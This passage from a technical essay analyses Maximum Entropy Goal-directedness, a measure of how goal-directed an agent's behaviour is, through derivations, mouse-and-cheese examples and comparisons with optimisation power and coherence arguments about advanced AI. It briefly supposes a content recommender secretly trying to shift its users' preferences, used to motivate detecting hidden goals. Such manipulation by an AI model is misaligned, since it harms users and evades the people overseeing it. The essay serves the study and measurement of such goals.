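The scale a can be negative. Multiplying the mouse's utility by −1 turns a liking for cheese into an aversion but leaves the set of maximum entropy policies unchanged. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, and one that always avoids it scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues argue that policies that do worse than chance should also score as goal-directed, because the score measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a utility function is an accident. A mouse that always misses the cheese, when chance alone would lead it there half the time, is evidently responding to the cheese. Counting such policies also matters for a measure meant to help with safety, since a system that reliably brought about the opposite of what people want would be at least as worrying as one that ignored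 them.

Still, it is odd to say that a mouse that runs from cheese is directed towards getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues offer an alternative that puts a minus sign in front of the score whenever the agent's expected utility is lower than the uniform policy's. The mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time then scores −0.19. Multiplying the utility function by a positive a leaves the signed score unchanged, and multiplying it by a negative a reverses the sign. The paper keeps the unsigned version for simplicity, so one has to check the sign of the best β to tell whether an agent with a high score is pursuing something or avoiding it.

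### The lowest and highest possible scores

MEG is never negative, because every maximum entropy policy set contains the uniform policy. The uniform policy has the highest entropy of all policies, so it is the most random one at its own level of expected utility. Predicting the agent's behaviour with it is the same as guessing uniformly, which scores zero, so the maximum over the set is at least zero. If the agent itself chooses uniformly, MEG is exactly zero, since no other prediction is more accurate.

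For the upper limit, a log probability is at most 0, which leaves only the baseline term:

$$0\le \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)\le\sum_{D\in\mathbf D}\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|.$$

An agent reaches the upper limit if its policy is the only optimal one. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, so a unique optimal policy must be deterministic. No other policy reaches the same expected utility, so this policy is the most random one that does. It is therefore in the set, and it predicts the agent with certainty. The same argument applies to a unique worst policy.

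The limit grows with the number of decisions and the number of options. MacDermott and colleagues note that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of goal-directedness. This is reasonable if the score is an amount of evidence, but awkward for ranking agents that face different tasks. For example, a mouse that plays the cheese game five times in a row and succeeds 80% of the time scores 5 × 0.193 = 0.96, which is more than the perfect mouse gets for playing once, although the perfect mouse is more reliable. Dividing by the upper limit would put the first mouse at 28% and the second at 100%, but MacDermott and colleagues don't do this.

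### Goals that the agent cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues also require that a system should not count as directed towards something it cannot influence. Suppose that no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions to its supposed utility. Then every policy has the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy policy set contains only the most random policy, which is the uniform one. Predicting behaviour from the goal is no better than guessing uniformly, so the score is zero however the agent behaves.

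The score requires a causal reading of the diagram. Suppose someone carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. Forcing them to carry one wouldn't change the weather, so the score for wanting rain is zero, while the score for wanting to stay dry can be as high as 0.69. Because umbrella and rain are perfectly correlated, a modeller who looked only at how likely rain is on days with umbrellas would wrongly conclude that carrying one makes rain more likely.

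Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition with three variations on the mouse:

- The mouse moves around a grid that contains no cheese.
- A stone, which can't move at all, takes the mouse's place.
- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

They argue that random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in all three cases. With no cheese to find, every strategy is optimal, so they conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They accept that the zero-influence result may already deal with the stone, but are unsure whether it deals with the black hole, where the mouse's choices do lead to different states.

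A policy can be optimal without being goal-directed, because MEG doesn't measure optimality. If every policy is optimal, every policy scores zero. In the grid without cheese, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts a random walk. This is the same prediction as uniform guessing, so the mouse scores zero whether it always turns right or moves at random. The score is also zero in the black hole example. The diagram may contain an arrow from the mouse's move to the outcome, but all policies still have the same expected utility, which is all the proof requires.

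Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that all behaviours in the grid without cheese are equally goal-directed towards cheese, because zero is the highest score any of them can get. This is true, but only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards cheese at all. A score of zero means that the goal is useless for predicting behaviour, even when no behaviour could score higher.

The paper's examples show, though, that the score can't distinguish wanting something from being able to affect it. A hungry mouse that searches an empty grid square by square wants cheese, but its score is zero because the model contains the grid as it is, without cheese, rather than as the mouse believes it to be. So a score of zero may mean that the agent lacks the goal, or that it has the goal but can't affect the outcome in that situation.

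The stone's score depends on how the modeller describes it. If the stone has only one option, staying put, its score can be at most log 1, which is zero. If the modeller gives it a decision that has no effect on where it ends up, the zero-influence result applies. Now suppose the decision variable is the stone's position, with the values "left", "right" and "centre". This is a legitimate causal model, since anyone can pick the stone up and put it on the left, where it will be next to the cheese half the time. The stone always stays in the centre and misses the cheese, so it gets the lowest possible utility. The best match, at β = −∞, divides the probability equally between the two ways of missing the cheese, staying put and going the wrong way. The score is log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41, so by this measure the stone is avoiding cheese. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it follows from the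 definition. As with Dennett's lectern, the modeller has to decide whether the stone ever had the other options.

### When several policies are equally good

The proof of the upper limit depends on the optimal policy being unique. This arguably makes the limit a rather special result, since many tasks have several equally good ways to succeed, and an agent that performs perfectly at such a task could score much lower than a perfect agent at a task with only one.

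It does get a lower score. For a single decision with n options, of which k are tied for best, the prediction at β = ∞ gives each of the tied options a probability of 1/k. An optimal agent then scores

$$\log\frac1k-\log\frac1n=\log\frac nk.$$

With ten options, the score is 2.30 if one is best, 1.61 if two tie for best, 0.69 if five do, and 0.11 if nine do. An optimal agent that always picks the same tied option scores no more than one that varies its choice among them, because the tied options serve the goal equally well.

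The reply to the objection is that evidence should work this way. An agent that follows the only optimal policy has done something that would be very unlikely by chance. If nine options out of ten are optimal, an agent without any goal would choose one of them 90% of the time, so an optimal choice is little evidence of a goal. If every option is optimal, we certainly don't want to give every agent the highest possible score. The quantity n/k is one divided by the probability that a random choice is optimal. The same holds for sequences of decisions when the outcomes involve no chance and the goal is all or nothing. In the two-step example of the previous section, three of the four routes give a utility of 1, so any optimal agent scores log(4/3) = 0.29.

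This reply seems right when the ties are exact. But suppose an agent has three options worth 1, 0.999 and 0, and always takes the first. This is the only optimal policy, and it scores log 3 = 1.10. If we raise the second option from 0.999 to 1, the score falls to log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. The drop would be the same however small the original gap between the first two options.

Any measure with the properties MacDermott and colleagues asked for will have such jumps. The perfect mouse scores 0.69 when the cheese is worth ±1, and because scale doesn't matter, it also scores 0.69 when the cheese is worth ±0.001 or ±0.000001. When the cheese is worth exactly zero, the mouse must score 0, because every policy is equally good. So a score can't be invariant to scale, zero for a constant utility and continuous unless it is zero for everything. The jump makes some sense, since an agent that always picks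 an option worth 1 over one worth 0.999 must in some way be sensitive to the difference. But a modeller rarely knows utilities to three decimal places, so a score that depends on whether two options are exactly tied is fragile.

### What counts as one action

Describing one optimal action as two lowers the score because it creates a tie. Suppose the mouse can move towards the cheese in two equivalent ways, such as leading with the left foot or the right, and can move away in one. The perfect mouse now has two optimal options out of three and scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, down from 0.69. With one way to move towards the cheese and two ways to move away, it scores log 3 = 1.10. In all three cases the mouse gets the cheese every time. The table extends the comparison to less reliable mice.

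| How often the mouse gets the cheese | One move towards, one away | Two towards, one away | One towards, two away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the mouse gets the cheese half the time, and its signed MEG score depends on how many moves lead each way. With one move each way, the mouse does as well as random choice and scores 0, meaning it is aimless. With two moves towards the cheese and one away, random choice would succeed two times in three, so the mouse does worse than chance and scores −0.06, which indicates a mild aversion to cheese. With two moves away and one towards, random choice would succeed one time in three, so the same mouse scores 0.06, which indicates a mild fondness for cheese.

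Whether this is a fault depends on what the options are. If a mouse at a real junction has one corridor that leads to cheese and ninety-nine that don't, always finding the right corridor is strong evidence that it is looking for cheese, and a score of log 100 = 4.6 is appropriate. If the ninety-nine options are a single corridor described in ninety-nine ways, the increase in the score comes only from the description. MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation of MEG that the score can change when a decision variable has a few coarse values instead of many fine ones. The definition has no rule for deciding which description is correct.

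Economists knew this problem long before MEG as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and so does each half the time. The company then paints half its buses blue. One would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time, but the Boltzmann formula treats the two colors as separate options, equally as good as driving, and gives a one in three chance of driving. This happens because, under the formula, the odds between any two options never depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes such cases as the main way the property fails, but also notes its practical advantage, that one can add or remove actions without recalibrating the relative preferences among the rest. The paper suggests testing whether the odds between two actions change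 as others are added or removed.

Economists' standard remedy is to sort similar options into groups, called nests, so that a new bus takes passengers mostly from the other buses. Robotics has adopted related ideas. *LESS is More* (2020), which seeks a better model of how people choose whole paths of movement, reviews several extensions of the basic formula that group identical or similar options. In one, a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. In the mouse example, the mouse would first choose to go to the cheese and then choose a foot.

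A simpler change would suit MEG better, since it leaves the rest of the definition intact. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives a more general form of the choice rule, in which each action a has a starting weight π₀(a) as well as a value q:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\beta(q_a-q_b)+\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}.$$

If all the starting weights are equal, this is the ordinary formula. But suppose we give the two moves towards the cheese a weight of ¼ each and the move away a weight of ½, and use these weights as the baseline instead of uniform guessing. The perfect mouse then scores log ½ − log ¼ = 0.69 and the 80% mouse scores 0.19, the same as when there was one move each way. Nobody seems to have proposed this version of MEG. Its drawback is that the modeller has to justify the weights, whereas uniform guessing at least looks neutral.

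Another option is to consider the results of actions instead of the actions themselves. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) studied the same difficulty in training, where a common method rewards an agent for keeping its actions random. If several actions lead to the same next state, random actions don't produce equally varied states. Baram and colleagues proposed maximising the entropy of the next state instead, and their algorithms for reducing redundancy worked on an artificial task with many duplicated actions and on standard benchmarks. In MEG, this would merge the mouse's two ways of reaching the cheese without anyone having to notice that they are equivalent. However, when the next state depends partly on chance, its entropy includes the randomness of the environment, which MEG uses causal entropy to exclude.

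## Why the known-utility score depends only on expected utility

In a Markov decision process, an agent's score for a fixed utility function depends on its policy only through the policy's expected utility. For example, one mouse in the cheese game might reach the cheese 80% of the time on either side, a second 65% of the time on the left and 95% on the right, and a third 100% of the time on the left and 60% on the right. They behave differently, but each has an expected utility of 0.6 and scores 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their definitions in a few steps.

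### The derivation

Let $V_t(s)$ be the soft value of a state, which is the log-sum-exp term in the recursion for soft-optimal policies:

$$V_t(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{d}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_t(d\mid s)\big).$$

A soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_t)$, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials amounts to subtracting $V_t$ in the exponent. So

$$\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\beta\big(Q_t(d\mid s)-V_t(s)\big).$$

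Here $Q_t$ is the expected value of the current utility plus the soft value of the next state. When the real agent acts according to π, the average log probability that the model assigns to its action at step t is therefore

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log\pi_\beta(D_t\mid S_t)\big]=\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[U_t+V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})-V_t(S_t)\big].$$

This step is valid because the real agent and the model agent face the same environment, so a given action in a given state leads to each next state with the same probability for both.

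Now add up the steps. The soft value of every state after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Nothing follows the last step, so what remains is

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\beta(D_t\mid S_t)\Big]=\beta\big(u-\mathbb E[V_1(S_1)]\big),$$

where u is the real agent's expected utility. The environment draws the first state before the agent does anything, so the last term is the same for every policy. Gleave and Toyer derive the same expression, with β absorbed into the reward, on the way to a learning rule for inverse reinforcement learning.

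It remains to choose the best β. As β changes, predictive accuracy changes at the rate $u-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal U]$, a formula that MacDermott and colleagues give for computing MEG. Accuracy therefore peaks when the model agent earns exactly as much as the real one. At that β the two agents have the same u, so the model predicts the real agent exactly as well as it would predict itself. Its accuracy at predicting itself is minus its own entropy, and it is the most random policy at that level of utility. Writing $H_{\max}(u)$ for the highest causal entropy of any policy with expected utility u, we get

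$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\sum_t\log|\mathrm{dom}(D_t)|-H_{\max}(u).$$

For the best and worst attainable utilities the same result holds in the limit as β goes to ∞ or −∞.

For the 80% mouse, β is log 2, and the sum of exponentials is 2 + ½ = 2.5. The accuracy is log 2 × 0.6 − log 2.5 ≈ 0.42 − 0.92 = −0.50, the same as in the direct calculation.

MEG is a maximum over model agents at every level of competence, but in a Markov decision process we only need to check the one that is as competent as the agent itself.

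Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is only approximate for a finite record of behaviour, because the observed transitions between states may not exactly match the environment's probabilities. An estimate of MEG from such a record uses the soft values of the agent's choices instead of the utility it received, so a run of lucky outcomes doesn't in itself raise the estimate.

The result can fail outside Markov decision processes. For example, the agent described earlier presses a red or blue button twice, earns 1 if the presses match, and can't remember its first press. If it always presses red first and then chooses at random, its expected utility is 0.5, the same as if it chose at random both times. The maximum entropy policy set includes a policy that presses red 75% of the time at each step. This policy predicts the agent that always presses red first better than uniform guessing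 does, so that agent scores 0.26, while the agent that chooses at random both times scores 0.

### How the score rises and falls

For any fixed β, predictive accuracy is a straight line as a function of the policy's expected utility u, with slope β. At each u, MEG is the highest of these lines minus the accuracy of uniform guessing, so it is convex in u. It is zero at the uniform policy's expected utility and increases as u moves away from that value in either direction, which is consistent with MEG's equal treatment of seeking and avoiding utility.

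The slope of the curve at any point is the best-fitting β, so the same improvement raises the score more near the top. When a mouse improves from finding the cheese half the time to 60% of the time, its score rises from 0 to 0.02. When it improves from 90% to 100%, its score rises from 0.37 to 0.69.

For a fixed utility function the curve has no jumps, so an agent that is close enough to optimal scores close to the optimal agent. But a very small loss of expected utility can still lower the score a lot. The earlier agent that always takes the first of three options worth 1, 0.999 and 0 scores 1.10. If it divides its choices equally between the first two, its expected utility drops only to 0.9995, but its score drops to 0.41.

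### The part of behaviour that the goal explains

A policy's distance from uniform randomness is the gap between the highest possible entropy and its own. The formula for MEG splits this distance into two parts:

$$\sum_t\log|\mathrm{dom}(D_t)|-H(\pi)=\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)+\big(H_{\max}(u)-H(\pi)\big).$$

MEG is the least regularity an agent needs to achieve expected utility u. The other term is any further regularity in the agent's behavior, which its goal does not explain. This term also measures how much better an observer could predict the agent's actions by knowing its policy rather than only its goal and u.

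| Mouse | Expected utility | Distance from uniform | Explained (MEG) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on both sides | 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 95% on the right, 65% on the left | 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.193 | 0.077 |
| 60% on the right, 100% on the left | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The utility function can explain none of an agent's behaviour, even when that behaviour is deterministic. Suppose an agent has three actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and it always takes the middle one. Its expected utility is 1, and the most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, so the agent scores 0. This seems right for the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing this utility, since tossing a coin between the worst and the best action would do just as well, though the agent may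 well want something else.

An agent that reliably does well, but not as well as it could, gets only part of the maximum score. With ten actions that pay 0 to 9, an agent that always takes the action paying 8 scores 0.92 out of a possible 2.30. The hypothesis that the agent wants money, with an expected payment of 8, predicts a mixture of 9s, 8s, 7s and a few lower payments. It doesn't predict that the agent will choose 8 every time, as it might if it stopped looking once it found a good enough result.

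The score also depends on the size of the utilities. If the worst of the three actions has utility −1000 instead of 0, the agent that always takes the middle one scores 0.40, because it avoids a large loss that random choice would incur a third of the time.

### How lucky a random agent would have to be

For the cheese game, the formula makes precise the idea that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. Let a mouse that moves at random play n rounds, and ask how likely it is to average at least u. For any positive β, the probability that the total T reaches nu is at most the expected value of $e^{\beta T}$ divided by $e^{\beta nu}$, because every run that reaches nu makes the ratio at least 1. This is the Chernoff bound, and for the random mouse it comes to

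$$P(\text{average}\ge u)\le\left(\frac{\tfrac12\big(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}\big)}{e^{\beta u}}\right)^{n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives −n times the predictive advantage of the model policy with that β. The tightest bound therefore comes from the β that maximises the advantage, and the result is

$$P(\text{average}\ge u)\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{MEG}}.$$

So the chance that a random mouse gets the cheese at least 80 times in 100 is at most exp(−19.3), or about 4 in a billion. The exact binomial probability is about 0.6 in a billion. The bound is about eight times too high, but this error matters less and less to the rate per round as the number of rounds grows. The exact probability corresponds to a rate of 0.213 nats per round for 100 rounds and 0.196 for 1,000, and the rate tends to the mouse's MEG of 0.193.

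The same argument covers sequences of decisions if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state. Gleave and Toyer show that a soft-optimal agent then gives each complete route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so routes take the place of the mouse's two moves. If the starting state varies, the random agent may also do well because it got easy starts, and MEG doesn't count that luck.

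The score also doesn't depend on luck in how things turn out. Suppose one move gives the mouse the cheese 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and the mouse always makes the better move. It is following the only optimal policy, so it scores 0.69, the maximum. Over 100 rounds, $e^{-n\,\mathrm{MEG}}$ is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, which is the chance that a random mouse would make the better move all 100 times. The chance that a random mouse gets the cheese at least 75 times is much higher, about 3 in 10 million, because it can make the worse move and still find cheese.

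MEG therefore measures how unlikely a random agent is to *choose* so well, because causal entropy leaves out the environment's randomness. This seems right for a measure of goals, since an agent deserves no credit for a lucky result. But it means the score can be read as the probability that chance alone would produce the agent's results only if the environment is deterministic.

### The price of doing better than chance

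The same quantity appears in a theory of bounded rationality. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) starts from the fact that a real decision-maker can't search without limit for the best action, and has to weigh the utility of an action against the cost of finding it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, developed this into a model that borrows the concept of free energy from physics. For a single decision, the agent chooses its probabilities p to maximise

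$$\sum_d p(d)\,U(d)-\frac1\beta\sum_d p(d)\log\frac{p(d)}{p_0(d)},$$

where $p_0$ is how it would behave without any deliberation. The sum on the right is the information cost, and 1/β is its price. When information is free, the agent simply maximises expected utility.

If $p_0$ is uniform, the solution is the Boltzmann formula, and the information it requires is the agent's MEG. MEG is then the least information that any agent starting from random behaviour must process to achieve expected utility u. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes this information as passing through a channel to whatever carries out the action. The 80% mouse needs 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per move. Someone who could see the cheese would need to send an otherwise random mouse only that much information, averaged over many moves, to steer it to the cheese 80% of the time.

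The theory also gives a meaning to the soft value in the derivation. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, the free energy of the decisions ahead is the guaranteed payoff that the agent would accept instead of facing them. For the 80% mouse, this payoff is 0.32, which is its expected utility of 0.6 minus 0.28 for the information it uses at a β of 0.69. Multiplying 0.28 by β gives the mouse's score of 0.19.

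MEG is an imperfect measure of effort for two reasons. It is the smallest departure from randomness needed to reach the agent's expected utility, and the agent may depart much further, as the mouse that always turns right does for no gain. It also depends on taking uniform behaviour as the starting point. An animal born with a reflex for finding cheese would have that reflex as its $p_0$, and following it would take no effort.

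### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of how strongly a process has steered the world towards what it prefers. The measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes, for example, takes two bits. Yudkowsky described the number as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if nothing were optimising, so a high value is evidence of optimisation.

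Over many rounds of the cheese game, optimisation power is almost the same measure as MEG. If we count each possible series of 100 successes and failures as one outcome and rank the series by how much cheese the mouse gets, the proportion with at least 80 successes is the same 6 in 10 billion as before. A mouse that gets the cheese exactly 80 times has therefore exerted 30.7 bits of optimisation power. Its MEG over the 100 rounds is 19.3 nats, or 27.8 bits. The difference per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

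For a single choice, Yudkowsky's measure differs from MEG because it uses only the order of the outcomes. An agent that takes the second-best of three actions scores log(3/2) = 0.41 nats on his measure whether the worst action has utility 0 or −1000, while its MEG is 0 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that MacDermott co-wrote before the MEG paper, argued that a second-best outcome should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best. It also rejected any measure that changes when the utilities are rescaled. The post found no measure that met all its requirements, but MEG meets these two.

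Yudkowsky also suggested, for cases with a known utility function, asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This is closer to MEG, since it scores choices rather than results. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that a measure needs some default for judging difficulty, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was basically the whole problem. MEG helps with this because its default is random action in the actual environment. Far fewer random walks end in a taco in the desert, so getting one there scores higher without anyone having to specify how likely tacos are. The modeller still has to decide which actions are possible.

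Another objection to both measures is that they ignore how competent optimisers are known to be. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the use of "at least this good" to the misuse of p-values. If every optimiser in the world is known to achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, however unlikely it would be by chance. MEG doesn't use a tail probability. It compares how well two policies predict what the agent did, but it picks the level of competence that fits best. Suppose that all mice either never miss or move at random. Eight successes in ten trials then prove that a mouse is random, yet the best-fitting cheese-seeker predicts those trials 6.9 times better than random choice, even though no such mouse exists.

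### Whether this is goal-directedness

For a given utility function and environment, MEG ranks agents that do better than chance by their expected utility. To tell which of two mice that both do better than chance is more directed towards cheese, we only need to compare how much cheese each gets on average.

Unlike expected utility, MEG lets us compare scores across goals and environments. One cannot interpret an expected utility of 0.6 without knowing the scale, what random behaviour would earn, and how hard it is to do better. MEG accounts for all of this in a single score, measured in nats. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 if it has two corridors to choose from, but 3.19 if it has a hundred and only one leads to cheese. A perfect mouse with two corridors scores only 0.69. Difficulty here means how unlikely success would be by chance, not how hard it is to work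 out which corridor is right, so the mouse would score the same if a sign marked the right corridor.

It is less clear that the result should be called goal-directedness. One can defend the name on Dennett's terms, since a liking for cheese doesn't predict that a mouse will do better on one side than the other, and a pattern the goal doesn't predict shouldn't count toward goal-directedness.

But expected utility can be high for reasons that have little to do with the goal. Suppose the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and a mouse always turns right without looking. It scores 0.37, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese and reaches it 90% of the time on either side, and nearly twice as much as the mouse that reaches it 80% of the time. Most people would say that only the mice that look are pursuing the cheese. Yudkowsky's test would also exclude the mouse that doesn't look. He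 wrote that there is no need to say a coin wants to land heads if it always does, and that one should ascribe goals only when there is no better description without them. "Always turns right" is a better description of this mouse because it predicts every move.

The unexplained part of the mouse's behaviour shows this. It is 0.33 nats for the blind mouse and 0 for the mouse that reaches the cheese 90% of the time whichever side the cheese is on. MacDermott and colleagues report only the explained part, but the unexplained part takes little extra work to compute when the policy is known, and a large value suggests that some hypothesis other than the goal would predict the agent better.

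## The score when the utility function is unknown

A mouse that always turns right scores well for the goal of getting cheese if the cheese is usually on the right, but the goal of turning right predicts its moves better. To find the goal that best predicts behavior, MacDermott and colleagues extended MEG to score many utility functions. Their motivating example is a case where someone suspects a content recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but has no clear idea how.

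They start with a family of causal influence diagrams that differ only in the probability tables of their utility variables. Each value θ of a parameter picks out one utility function, and all the values together give a class $\mathcal U^\Theta$. The unknown-utility MEG of a policy is its highest known-utility MEG over the class:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U^\Theta}(\pi)=\max_{\mathcal U\in\,\mathcal U^\Theta}\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi).$$

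Sometimes the modeller can't write down a class but can name the variables that the system might care about. MacDermott and colleagues call these the target variables T, and they define the score towards T as the maximum over every function that assigns a number to each possible value of T:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf T}(\mathbf D)=\max_{\mathcal U:\ \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf T)\to\mathbb R}\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi).$$

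Here π is the system's actual behaviour, $P(\mathbf D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_{\mathbf D})$. If T contains several variables, the utility function assigns a number to each combination of their values.

There are infinitely many such functions, but adding a constant to one or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the score. Suppose T records only whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function is then two numbers, U(cheese) and U(no cheese). If U(cheese) is larger, subtracting U(no cheese) from both and dividing by the difference turns them into 1 and 0, so all such functions represent the same goal. Likewise, all functions where U(no cheese) is larger represent one goal, and all those where the two are equal represent another. That leaves three candidates: liking cheese, disliking it and not caring. The unsigned score is the same for liking and disliking and zero for not caring,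 so one calculation is enough. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 towards T.

With three or more values, finding the utility function takes a real search. If the mouse can end up with cheddar, brie or nothing, fixing the scale and zero point doesn't determine how good brie is relative to the other two. With n values, n − 2 numbers are still undetermined.

Adding a variable to T never lowers the score, since a utility function need not depend on the new variable. A modeller who adds enough variables can therefore make almost any system look goal-directed.

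### Goals that fit any behaviour

If T contains the agent's own actions and everything it observes when it acts, then for any deterministic policy there is a utility function that assigns 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to any other. No other policy does as well in the situations the agent reaches, so an agent following any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem but describe it as a result about the actions alone. In general, the result needs the observations too. The mouse that always reaches the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so a utility function defined only on its moves predicts its direction no better than guessing.

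Policies that involve chance also have goals that fit them perfectly, as a short argument from the definitions shows. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the utility of each action be its own log probability:

$$\mathcal U=\sum_{D\in\mathbf D}\log\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D).$$

The expected utility of π is then −H(π). Let ρ be any other policy with the same expected utility. A policy's entropy can't exceed its cross-entropy under another policy's predictions, so

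$$H(\rho)\le-\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\sum_{D}\log\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)\Big]=-\mathbb E_\rho[\mathcal U]=-\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]=H(\pi).$$

This makes π the most random policy at its own level of utility, which puts it in the maximum entropy policy set. It is also the best possible prediction of itself, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi)=\sum_{D\in\mathbf D}\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|-H(\pi).$$

(If π varies its choices but never takes some action, no finite utility fits it exactly. Ever larger penalties on that action bring the score as close to this value as one likes, so the "maximum" in the definition should strictly be a supremum, a limit that the scores may approach without reaching.)

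The right-hand side is the policy's distance from uniform randomness. With this T, every policy has a goal that fits it exactly or arbitrarily closely, so requiring predictions to follow from a goal excludes nothing. The score therefore measures only how regular the agent is.

A language model is a practical example, since its text consists of its actions, which are choices of tokens (words or pieces of words) made one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. If it had a vocabulary of 50,000 and chose without randomness, it would score log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats per token towards its text and prompt together, whether it was drafting a contract or repeating one word. If it chose with an average entropy of 1 nat per token, it would score 9.8. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful.

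The same trick is central to a dispute about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices nobody can exploit must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea can end up with the original drink and less money. Some people took such arguments to imply that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed.

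The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to this inference. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, restates his reasoning. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. So if some behaviour doesn't count as goal-directed, coherence can't imply goal-directedness.

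Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments still favour goal-directedness, which she describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection. On this view, it matters whether a utility function is a *good* model of the system, not just whether one exists.

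MEG is one way to make "good model" precise, but it helps only if T is restricted. When T contains everything the agent sees and does, the calculation above agrees with Shah, since a perfect model always exists. Coherence arguments don't help to choose a narrower T, because they concern whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not what the preferences are about. To conclude that an AI system will pursue outcomes in the world, we need a further reason to think it cares about outcomes.

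### Utilities over states

MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by leaving the agent's actions out of T. In a Markov decision process, for example, they suggest using the states as T. Whether this works depends on how the utility function is allowed to combine the states.

Suppose the environment is deterministic and, from any state, different actions lead to different states. A mouse on a grid is an example, if we ignore the walls. Anyone who knows where the mouse was at each step can work out every move it made. A utility function over whole histories of states can therefore reward the same behaviour as a utility function over actions, and every deterministic policy gets the top score again. The definition allows such functions if T is the set of all the states, because it allows any function of the joint values of the variables in T.

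Randomness in the environment doesn't necessarily rule out trivial goals. If the mouse's moves succeed only three times in four, a utility function that rewards being on the right still makes "always try to go right" uniquely optimal, because trying to go right makes ending up there more likely. In a single decision, every action is uniquely optimal for some utility function unless its outcome distribution is a mixture of those of other actions. Suppose the mouse has a third option, a trapdoor that drops it on the left or right with equal chance. No utility function over where it lands can make the trapdoor the uniquely best choice, and a mouse that always takes it scores zero.

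A stronger restriction is to give each state a fixed utility and sum these over all steps. For example, a mouse that can choose at every step which of two rooms to be in next might pace back and forth between them. Over four moves, it spends two steps in each room. A mouse that chose at random would do the same on average, so both have the same expected utility whatever the rooms' utilities are, and the pacing mouse scores 0. If the utility function could depend on the whole history, the same mouse would score 4 log 2 ≈ 2.77.

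The restriction disappears if each step has its own utility function, because these functions could reward the second room on odd steps and the first room on even ones. It also disappears if the state includes the mouse's previous room, since the utility function can then reward a change of room. Summing over states therefore excludes trivial goals only if the states don't record too much.

It can also exclude real goals. The pacing animal might be a guard dog on patrol, which most people would say has a purpose.

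Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what utility functions of this step-by-step kind can express. Their rewards may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. One example is the set of policies that always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

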